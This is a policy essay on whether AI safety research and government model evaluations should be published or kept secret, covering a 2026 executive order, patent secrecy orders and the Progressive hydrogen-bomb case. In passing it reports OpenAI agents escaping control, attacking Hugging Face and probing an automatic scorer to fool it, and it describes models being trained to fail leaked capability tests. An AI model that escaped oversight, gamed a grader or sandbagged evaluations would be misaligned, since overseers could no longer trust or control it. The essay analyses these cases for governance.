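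Computer security researchers usually report a flaw to the people who can fix it before telling the public. OpenAI did this with flaws that its agents had exploited in Artifactory, a package-management system made by JFrog. According to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI reported one flaw to JFrog on 6 July, later helped it test patches, and then described the flaws publicly.

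A weakness in a model's safeguards is only partly like a software flaw. A company that runs the model on its own servers can change the safeguards for all its users at once. But it may not have a complete fix, since training a model to resist one wording can leave it vulnerable to another. Researchers who waited for a complete fix might never publish.

A research group that finds a weakness in AI models would do well to give the affected developers the full details immediately and set a publication date. Until then, it could tell the public that the weakness exists and roughly how serious it is. After that date, it could describe the general method and the fix, but leave out working examples if some models are still vulnerable.

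### What companies publish and hold back

Companies contribute a good deal of the open safety literature. For January 2020 to March 2025, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 255 papers on safety and reliability from the AI companies it covered and 438 from the universities, dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Safety made up about 20% of the companies' papers on generative AI, compared with 14% of the universities'. Most of the companies' safety work was on alignment and testing, and little was on problems that appear after release.

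Safety research as a whole has grown quickly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4% of the papers accepted at the venues it studied. *Brainrot* (2026) put the 2025 total at over 2,000, about 12% of papers at leading conferences. The two counts cover different venues. Neither separates company papers from university papers, and paper counts can't show how much work the companies did not publish.

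Anthropic published much of its 2026 work on automated safety research. It released the code for the agents' working environment so that others could use it to align their own models. It also released data sets and baselines for the earlier experiments. Some of this could help with capabilities, because a system that improves a model's safety scores could also be used to try to improve its coding scores. The results also suggest which parts of the system matter. When the researchers removed the forum where agents shared their findings, the share of the gap closed fell from 23% to 17%, although they tried this only once.

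The announcement may also reveal something about Anthropic's private methods. It describes the solution that used about 2,400 examples as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production alignment procedure. If efficiency is measured by the number of examples, the production procedure uses about 36 million, a number the announcement doesn't give.

The reports on the Hugging Face attack show what a company will publish about its own failure. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, the day after it found evidence that its agents were responsible. On 26 August it released a 37-page report, alongside a 91-page outside analysis by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI's report covers how the agents escaped, which warnings staff missed and what the company planned to change. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted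 that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt, any code, and the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI staff had already shown at a conference. Hugging Face's own report included code.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the tight conditions under which the outside investigators worked. OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public, except the general scope and terms of the work. To protect its intellectual property, it let them quote only 30 of the more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in their private report, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

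After studying about 1,300 transcripts of the attack, the investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce the test answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This corrected the usual account in the press, which was that the agents were trying to steal the answers. A developer who believed the press account would protect the answers and might leave the scorer exposed.

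The removals are harder to defend as a safety measure. Another developer would need to know how OpenAI trained such a persistent model in order to avoid the same mistake. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model to persist and to work with other agents, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR also acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced its editing decisions.

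### A test for officials

An official in a government AI project could decide what to do with a safety result by answering three questions.

- Does the result add capability? The project can train one model with the method and one without it, then compare their scores. Chen and colleagues used a similar comparison to reject methods that made models less capable, and an official could use it to look for gains. Only a gain that rivals couldn't get from published methods should count.
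- Does it expose an unrepaired weakness? The official should find out which systems have the weakness, who can repair them and how long that will take.
- Do others need it to be safe? They do if a developer without the result would be more likely to build or run a dangerous model. A general method for detecting deception would qualify, while a fault in one secret model's filter would not.

| Adds capability | Exposes an unrepaired weakness | Others need it | What to do |
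|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes or no | Publish |
| Yes | No | Yes | Publish the method, and consider keeping back the data or code that provides most of the gain |
| Yes | No | No | Treat it like any other training method |
| Yes or no | Yes | Yes | Warn affected developers now, and publish after the repair or on a fixed date |
| Yes or no | Yes | No | Keep it secret until the repair, then ask the questions again |

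The official would still have to describe the damage from disclosure before classifying anything, as Executive Order 13526 requires. The test also doesn't settle the judgement about military models. If a method mainly makes a model more obedient, the official has to decide whether a rival's accidents with the model would be worse than the rival's use of it in battle.

Classifying a weakness would also make it harder to warn other developers, because staff couldn't share the details with engineers who lack clearances, including most of those who could fix it. Treating it as controlled unclassified information would be better, if one of that label's categories applied, because those engineers could then see the details.

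## Should evaluations of powerful models be public?

An evaluation can be partly public and partly secret. Suppose a government agency tests whether a new model can break into a company's computer network. At least five pieces of information about the test can be open or secret independently of one another:

- The fact that the test took place. The agency tested this model in June, before its release.
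- The method. The model gets ten attempts at a simulated network of twenty machines, without human help.
- The questions. These are the exact tasks, here the layout of the network and the flaws that the testers planted in it.
- The results. The model took over the network in six attempts out of ten.
- The threshold. Five successes would lead the government to ask for a limited release.

Exam boards already divide information this way. They publish the date, the format and often the pass mark, but keep the questions secret until the exam.

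### Private questions and dangerous questions

Testers often keep questions private so that models can't train on them. Developers collect much of their training text from the internet, so a model may have seen a published question and its answer before the test. If a model can really solve a share p of the questions, but has also memorised a share c of them, then

Measured score = p + c × (1 − p)

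A model that can solve 40% of the tasks and has memorised a quarter of them scores 55%.

When the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model looked roughly level with the leading American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had selected and reported. It did worse on some of CAISI's other tests, including a software engineering test with unpublished questions. Memorisation could help explain the gap, but DeepSeek may instead have reported the benchmarks that suited its model. CAISI couldn't have picked out the tests on which the model did badly, because it had committed to its list of tests beforehand.

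Leaked questions can cause a test for dangerous capabilities to underestimate what a model can do. A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to score low, and if it knows the questions, it can train the model to fail those tasks while leaving the rest of its ability intact.

Keeping questions private for these reasons puts fairly few restrictions on testers. They can work on the questions without security clearances, share them with a foreign institute and publish them after writing replacements. The main difficulty is that testing a model on the developer's servers reveals the questions to the developer, so the testers need the company to agree not to keep them.

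Other test questions would be dangerous to publish even if no model ever trained on them. A good question about weapons design can reveal which step is difficult, even without the answer. It remains dangerous after the testers replace it, so classification makes sense here. But then the testers need clearances and a protected network, and the developer's engineers may never learn which questions their model answered, which makes the problem harder to fix.

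An official would find it hard to classify test questions just to keep the test valid, since Executive Order 13526 allows classification only when disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The official could argue that leaked questions might allow a dangerous model to pass, but ordinary confidentiality would usually be enough to prevent a leak.

### The order of 2 June 2026

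The American government has classified much of its newest test of AI models. Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the models' advanced cyber capabilities. The process sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

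The order classifies the whole process without distinguishing between its method, questions and results. The NSA may have good reasons to hide some of it. The agency's work includes breaking into foreign networks, so its test tasks could draw on software flaws that it still uses or that nobody has fixed.

The order also required the agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is developing is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing of new models, and it doesn't designate the framework as classified.

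Officials finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August but didn't publish it. When reporters asked, a White House official said the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" information just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Some of the framework's contents came out anyway. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that, according to people briefed on the framework, it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. One source summarised the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. The companies had commented on a draft, but officials didn't let them scan or photograph the final version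 at the August meeting, so they were working largely from memory (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

Neither the government nor a company that submits a model for review has to publish the results or say whether the company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said so.

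### The framework becomes a national security secret

On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) seeks records including the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for giving or refusing access, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The nonprofit thus accepted the line that the June order seemed to draw between a secret test and an unclassified procedure.

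On 30 October the government declined to release key documents on its AI testing framework, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The fullest account is *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a little-known site that links to the government's letter. The government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, including the seven-page framework dated 31 July, and said it could not separate out any part for release. It cited national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal advice.

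The national security exemption applies only to information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. The government was therefore claiming that at least some of the framework was classified, although an official had described it as unclassified in August. The official may have been careless, or someone may have classified the document later. Executive Order 13526 allows an agency to classify a document after someone requests it, but only one document at a time and with a senior official's involvement.

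The letter's wording doesn't make the classification level clear either. Bot Mutiny quotes it as predicting "grave damage to national security", which doesn't match the order's wording for Secret or Top Secret.

At least part of the seven pages could probably be released, since the June order lists the subjects the framework was to cover, including intellectual property and nondisclosure. A few passages may well deserve protection, such as details of how the government guards an unreleased model.

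Most of the other records were messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists. That is a reasonable commercial reason for secrecy, but the government claimed the national security exemption for these records too.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by 6 November. Later that month, senior officials were still discussing the voluntary tests at a closed White House meeting, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News reported, citing Bloomberg.

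### Tests that governments publish

Other government testers publish a good deal about the same kind of capability. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on two Chinese models with published weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It described narrow tasks, which measure particular cyber skills at four levels of difficulty, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack from beginning to end. The report also cites internal tests from 2025, so AISI evidently does some testing that it doesn't report at the time.

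AISI and CAISI then jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. CAISI switched off the safeguards on the American models in the comparison to measure the most they could do. On 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code. The most capable comparison models did so on an average of 20, according to TechInformed.

Officials evidently don't treat every cyber score as secret. CAISI wrote in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that the model was less capable than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, two American models already on sale. CAISI's task includes assessing both American and adversary systems (CAISI), but its reports on the DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models use American ones mainly for comparison. The NSA tests models that nobody can buy yet, and its tests may be harder.

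The published reports leave out many of the questions, since the testers use private benchmarks alongside public ones. They can still put the results on a common scale. CAISI's method is inspired by item response theory, which exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. In its simplest form, the theory gives each model an ability a and each task a difficulty d:

Probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

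A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty matches its ability, and an 88% chance at one that is two points easier. The testers estimate ability and difficulty together from all the results. They can then publish a model's ability without publishing any of the questions, although readers have to trust that the questions are good.

Readers need the method to understand a result. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a whole network, but TechInformed pointed out that the testers had deliberately built in a path for the attack. The network also had no defenders, and the testers did not penalize the model for commands that would have set off alerts. A newspaper that knew only the result could not have explained why a real company would be harder to attack.

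The number of tasks matters too. In December 2024 CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart published results for OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before its release. The model solved 45% of 40 public cyber challenges, against 35% for the best of the models they compared it with. For a score p on n tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For o1 that is about 15 percentage points either way, so readers can see that its four-task lead might have been luck. If the agencies had announced only that o1 was the most capable model so far, outsiders could not have known how weak the evidence was.

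### System cards

AI companies publish test results in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their abilities, faults and safeguards. In a trial reported in Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who had the model's help scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The card explained the trial and gave the scores but omitted the plans and the full marking scheme, which would have shown readers what a good plan contains.

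Anthropic was less open about nuclear weapons in the same card. It disclosed that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons, tests its models. But Anthropic doesn't publish the results, and the NNSA gives the company only high-level measurements and advice.

System cards have helped make detailed reporting normal in the industry, and they often include unflattering results. But the developer chooses which tests to run and which to report, and a card usually appears on the day of release, too late for outsiders to object. A model that a company uses only internally may never get one. Companies also publish their own thresholds, often in words rather than numbers, such as whether a model gives meaningful help to someone with basic training. Two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a model has met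 such a threshold.

### A filter for nuclear weapons questions

In 2025 Anthropic and the NNSA showed that officials can use secret knowledge to build a safeguard and still describe the safeguard publicly. They wanted a filter that would detect when someone was using Claude to work on a nuclear weapon, without interrupting students, doctors or people discussing energy policy. The NNSA's experts knew which details were dangerous and Anthropic's staff didn't, but the experts couldn't share nuclear secrets, and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations.

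The NNSA's experts, who had been testing Claude models since 2024, wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones. They wrote it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's technical staff to read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a model that sorts conversations into categories. The partners tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts instead of real users' messages.

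Anthropic reported that the filter caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. It gave the overall accuracy as 96%. The company then started using the filter on some of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the filter wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news.

A filter with a perfect record on a small test can still make mistakes like these. If 100 of the prompts were harmless, a filter that wrongly flags nearly 3% of harmless prompts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. At that rate, it would wrongly flag nearly 30,000 of every million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

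Outsiders can't check the 94.8% figure, because the list of signs and the test prompts are not public. They also can't tell how well the filter would work against someone who understood it and disguised their questions. But another developer can learn from the public description that the approach is feasible and ask the NNSA for the same help. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for that purpose. If the partners had classified the whole project, other companies might not have known they could ask for this help.

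### What attackers and rivals could learn

The best argument for keeping results secret is that a good evaluation shows what a model is useful for. A criminal who wants to attack Chrome could learn from the Kimi K3 report that the leading American models are much better at it, though the criminal would still have to get past their safeguards. Results for an unreleased model could also show a rival state what American agencies will soon be able to do. Semafor argued that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start, which could be strategically valuable in both cyber attack and defence.

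Keeping evaluation results secret is useful while the government is acting on them. If an unreleased model can break into software that many hospitals use, officials should warn the hospitals and the software's maker before they tell everyone else. Secrecy is much less useful once the software is fixed, or once the model goes on sale and customers can test it themselves. If the model's weights are published, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test on the first day, so classifying the results would mainly keep them from defenders who can't afford to run the test.

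Secrecy may also encourage companies to be frank. Shorouk News reported that officials at the November meeting recommended limiting companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, because fear of punishment might stop them from sharing important information. A company might similarly hesitate to lend the government an unreleased model if a bad score would be reported the next day. That is a good reason to delay publication until the company has had time to respond, but not to withhold the result permanently, since customers need to know about a bad score even more than a good one.

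### Secret thresholds

Officials can also argue that a developer who knows the threshold will aim just below it. In the example of the simulated network, a company that knew the limit was five successes could train its model until it managed only four. But to do this reliably, the company would also need to know the tasks or have very similar ones. Testers can briefly retrain the model on similar tasks to see whether an ability it seems to lack comes back. Keeping the tasks private and running a check like this would do more to prevent gaming than keeping the threshold secret.

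A secret threshold also prevents the public from checking whether the government applies the same rule to everyone. If a favoured company's model succeeded six times out of ten, officials could raise the limit to seven without its competitors knowing. There is no evidence that this has happened, but Protect Democracy is right that the public cannot rule it out.

The uncertainty affects honest companies too, since many of them didn't know what was in the rulebook. Semafor reported industry concerns that firms that hadn't been briefed might stay out of the voluntary review because they knew too little about it. The public would then get less testing because of the secrecy. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote, according to Fortune (2026).

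Other developers also can't learn from evaluations that are kept secret. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Protect Democracy pointed out that researchers working on this kind of failure couldn't know whether the government's review tests for it. They might duplicate the government's work, or all assume that the government was already doing it. According to Axios, the framework also had no process for reporting such incidents to the public.

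Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) criticizes the secrecy but accepts that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions of the framework. The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information (TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*). Both positions are compatible with publishing the framework and classifying the dangerous tasks.

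The threshold is the hardest item to sort into public or secret, because an exact number may mean little without the tasks and may give clues about what the NSA can do. But the government could keep the tasks and the numerical cut-off secret and describe the threshold by its consequences, for example by saying that a model is covered if it can take over a defended company network without human help. Developers would then know roughly whether their models were covered. An inspector with a clearance, from outside the agencies that run the test, could check that the secret number matched the public description and that nobody had changed it for a particular company.

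The government could announce each review when the model is released, along with the general method and the number of tasks. If a result exposed an unrepaired flaw in someone's software, the government could withhold that result until the flaw was repaired or a fixed date passed, as it would for any other safety finding of this kind. The classification guide for the tests could list the dangerous tasks as secret and the rest of this information as unclassified, so that engineers would know what they could discuss in public.

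## Can the government classify AI research it did not pay for?

Companies do most frontier AI research with their own money, so Executive Order 13526 generally doesn't cover it. Officials who want to restrict this research can turn to two older statutes, conditions on money and access, and export controls like those they used against Anthropic in June 2026. Each covers only part of AI research, and the First Amendment limits how officials can use them.

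### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act applies directly to private research. It defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is secret as soon as it exists, without any official decision, and stays secret until officials remove it from the category. Lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified". A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home from library books would hold Restricted Data, and she would break the law if she passed it on with reason to believe it would injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

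Congress created this rule in 1946, when it was making the production of fissionable material a government monopoly. In a brief that Goodale quoted in the New York Law Journal, government lawyers later argued that the rule was "not so surprising" in that context. The same argument would be weak for AI, where private companies lead and the government is their customer.

The Act covers only a small part of AI. If a chatbot worked out a nuclear weapon design that officials had never released, its answer would presumably be Restricted Data, no matter who asked. A general training method would not be Restricted Data, even if it produced a model that could answer advanced questions about nuclear physics.

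Officials have claimed similar powers over other fields. In April 1977 two NSA officials suggested to the National Science Foundation that a presidential directive gave them control over all work on cryptography. The foundation's staff replied that they had already checked and no such directive covered research. The NSA officials said they would have to get a law passed. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a House Committee on Government Operations report that describes the meeting, found no evidence that private ideas in cryptography are born classified.

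### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can apply to any technology, but only when someone seeks a patent. The Patent Office shows the defence agencies applications that might affect national security. If the head of an agency believes disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the office must issue a secrecy order, which withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to reveal the invention. An order lasts a year, but the agency can keep renewing it. In 1980 an inventor who wilfully disobeyed risked two years in prison, a $10,000 fine and the loss of the application.

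An agency can meet this test more easily than the one in the executive order, because the agency head's opinion is enough. Inventors can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation, but the House Committee on Government Operations called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders that its patent board had requested. No court had reviewed whether an order was appropriate.

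Secrecy orders can also outlast the reasons for them. In 1963 the government imposed one on a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, partly because the technology had advanced, but the order stayed in force until February 1975.

In September 2018, 5,792 secrecy orders on inventions were in effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Most orders concern inventions developed with government involvement (Federation of American Scientists, 2016, citing Patent Office figures), but in fiscal 2017 officials imposed 39 new orders on private inventors in whose work the government had no property interest (Federation of American Scientists, 2017).

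An AI developer can avoid the Invention Secrecy Act by not applying for a patent. Companies can keep a training method as a trade secret, and university researchers often post a paper before they think about patents. American law gives them a year after publication to apply, but a secrecy order issued once the paper is public would hide very little. The Act would therefore mostly affect inventors who want the commercial protection of a patent. Gross found that wartime secrecy delayed follow-on work by this group.

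### Conditions on money and access

The government can also ask a company to agree to secrecy in exchange for something the company needs, such as a military contract, a site for a data centre or intelligence about hackers. Or it could buy the research, which would then fall under the executive order.

In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for prepublication review. He had published a book without submitting it, and the Court let the government take his profits. It did so even though the government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. An AI engineer who made a similar promise to get a security clearance could need permission to publish some unclassified work.

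Universities have sometimes successfully resisted contract clauses that restrict publication. In 1991 a federal judge struck down a clause that let a health agency stop Stanford researchers from publishing preliminary findings on an artificial heart device. Prepublication review clauses in university contracts and grants also caused conflict between the government and academic cryptographers, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). A company that needs nothing from the government can refuse to agree to such clauses.

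### The hydrogen bomb article

When a court or agency forbids someone to publish, lawyers call it a prior restraint, and courts presume that it violates the First Amendment. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Two justices wrote that the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

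Eight years later, the government persuaded a judge that an article planned for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, met this test. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb works by reading published material, touring weapons plants and interviewing people who knew the subject. The government didn't argue that he had seen classified documents. The magazine's editor wanted to show that secrecy did not make the country safe and that citizens needed an informed debate.

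In February 1979 *The Progressive* sent the article to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. Officials decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren had to decide how much of the article was already public. Scientists supporting the magazine thought an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists could work out the "secret" from public documents (*The United States vs. The Progressive*). Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, testified for the government that the public literature did not reveal the design.

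Warren agreed with Bethe. He also reasoned that even where the facts were public, Morland had needed skill to recognise and combine the relevant ones. This reasoning applies the mosaic theory to a private citizen's compilation.

Warren doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article alone, since that takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and succeed sooner. Unlike the Pentagon Papers, the article concerned current weapons technology, and a specific statute prohibited its disclosure. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously harm press freedom but could be corrected later, while wrongly letting it publish might lead to nuclear war.

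Warren gave no formula, but his comparison amounts to a calculation of expected harm. Let p be the probability that publication leads to a catastrophe, D the damage from the catastrophe, and C the cost of suppressing an article that would have been harmless. A judge should then stop publication if

p × D > (1 − p) × C

If D is a million times C, a probability of about one in a million is enough. Some AI researchers think their field could cause human extinction, so a judge could use this reasoning to suppress almost any advance in it. The test from the Pentagon Papers case is much stricter because it requires the harm to be nearly certain and immediate.

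On 26 March Warren offered to send the dispute to five mediators, an idea based on a brief from the Federation of American Scientists. The magazine declined, and he issued a preliminary injunction. While the magazine's appeal was pending, Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, described the bomb's design in a letter to a senator. The government obtained an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley that planned to print the letter, but a Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed it in September. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The appeals court never ruled on the injunction, so Warren's decision doesn't bind other courts.

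The magazine had to pay about $250,000 in legal expenses. At a congressional hearing in 1980, Representative Paul McCloskey asked whether the Energy Department's main weapon was the threat of using the law rather than the law itself. A lawyer for the department replied that this "may very well be true". The lawsuit also confirmed that Morland was largely right. If the government sued to suppress an AI paper, it would similarly show rival laboratories which of the year's thousands of papers deserved their attention.

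### Source code and model weights

Morland wrote in English, but AI researchers also publish programs and weights. Courts first considered whether programs are speech when the government used export controls against cryptographers. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department required a licence. A district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel ruled that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The appeals court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place.

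Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

Neither case settles whether weights are speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write, read and discuss algorithms, but nobody discusses a model's trillion numbers one by one. Mark and Scher see weights as more like object code, the version of a program that a computer runs.

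The line between releasing weights and publishing research is not always clear, because interpretability researchers study weights directly, and a scientist may publish a small model's weights so that others can check a claim about it. Even so, courts have usually upheld rules that target what software does. In 2001, for example, an appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. A law against releasing dangerous weights would therefore probably do better in court than a law against publishing papers on how to train them. This gives protecting only weights and security measures a legal advantage over broader secrecy, at least for private research.

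### An Atomic Energy Act for AI

Mark and Scher nevertheless think Congress could write a law to classify private AI research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of dangerous AI. In the paper, Mark and Scher treat research classification and model licensing as sound policies and look for versions that courts would uphold.

Licensing research is easier to defend than classifying it. Courts may accept a licensing system that affects speech if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to judges, and if the government has to justify each refusal. To classify research, the government would have to stop people from publishing, which would be a prior restraint of the kind that Judge Warren allowed and the Supreme Court refused.

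Mark and Scher also conclude that existing law gives no agency the power to classify private AI research. Courts now expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency regulates a question of major economic or political significance. The Defense Production Act, which presidents use to secure supplies for national defence, is a poor substitute because it doesn't clearly let them restrict knowledge. Mark and Scher therefore suggest a new statute modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, under which named agencies could classify specified kinds of AI research wherever it took place. The statute would have to be explicit and precise to withstand a court challenge, and the government would need hard evidence of direct, immediate and irreparable harm before it could block a publication.

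The government's main difficulty would be proving that publication would cause harm. The destructive power of a hydrogen bomb was well known in 1979, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated comparable destruction. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives the government a better example because it shows that a model can do harm on its own, but it doesn't show that publishing a particular paper would cause harm.

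Slow procedures are another problem. They calculate that approval for collecting information from companies can take up to 208 days, and that reviews of new rules and periods for public comment add months more. They want Congress to exempt the AI agency from much of this process. But if the agency often changed its rules without consulting anyone, researchers would struggle to know what they could publish, and courts might find the rules too vague.

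They also accept that AI secrecy would be extremely hard to enforce, since developing AI may not require materials as scarce as those for a nuclear bomb. Even classification didn't stop Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, from leaking documents about the war in Ukraine to online chat groups.

### Restraint by agreement

Scientists sometimes agree not to publish even when no law compels them. In 1940 American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission that might help Germany, which *Security Classification of Information* describes as extraordinary for academic scientists. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite incorrectly and turned to heavy water, but they could never obtain enough of it. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing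 on fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and urged Stalin to build a bomb.

The physicists were a small group with a common enemy, and they understood the danger. The NSA had less success when it asked cryptographers for similar restraint. In April 1978 it imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee whose research the National Science Foundation had supported, and withdrew it within months after protests. According to the National Academies, the NSA told the foundation in 1980 that publishing the likely results of proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest would seriously harm national security. The agency suggested that Adleman and Rivest discuss NSA funding instead.

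A study group of academics and NSA representatives then looked for a compromise. In 1981 it recommended that the NSA invite cryptographers to submit papers before publication. Authors could refuse to submit a paper or ignore the agency's advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* describes the result as an agreement on prior review that the NSA had requested and received. The House committee had worried that the group's public members were accepting on faith that open cryptography posed threats that nobody could specify.

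The arrangement did not stop academic cryptography from growing, and it did little to keep an important paper secret if someone wanted to release it. In 1989 the NSA persuaded Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Someone gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

Biologists faced a similar request in 2011. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health had funded the work. In December an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general findings but omit the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the experiments. It wanted trusted scientists to receive those details privately. In January 2012 flu researchers paused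 such experiments for 60 days, then extended the pause to a year.

The journals delayed the papers, but officials could not find a workable way to share the missing details with the scientists who needed them. In March the board reviewed revised versions. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Fouchier first had to get an export licence from the Dutch government, so the restraint on his paper was not entirely voluntary.

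The biologists' agreement gave reviewers time to reread the papers, which was useful even though they eventually approved both. AI companies could agree to a similar delay for a dangerous finding, but would need to decide beforehand who could receive the withheld details. They also compete more directly than the flu laboratories did, and a company that expects a rival to publish next month has little reason to wait.

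### What Congress would have to decide

To classify private AI research under a new law, Congress would have to grant the power clearly and decide whether to make a whole category secret from the moment of creation or let officials classify individual findings. A category such as "all data concerning the training of advanced models" would be far too broad, because it could cover a student's homework. Classifying findings individually would be slower, but officials would have to identify each finding and describe the damage its disclosure could cause, as they do for the government's own information. The law should also exempt published work, set an end date, require the government to go to court quickly, and offer compensation that inventors can actually obtain.

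The hardest question is how officials would learn about a finding in time. If every AI researcher had to submit papers for approval, the government would in effect be licensing publication. Without that requirement, officials would depend on luck, as they did with Morland's article, which they knew about because the magazine sent it to them. McCloskey pointed out that the Energy Department could not review private citizens' work in advance and still do its basic job.

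Supporters of such a law can argue that the most dangerous discovery is likely to come from a company, and that nobody can take it back once it is public. Voluntary restraint may fail when a company stands to profit from publishing. A law could also give companies clearer rights than they had in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models by letter.

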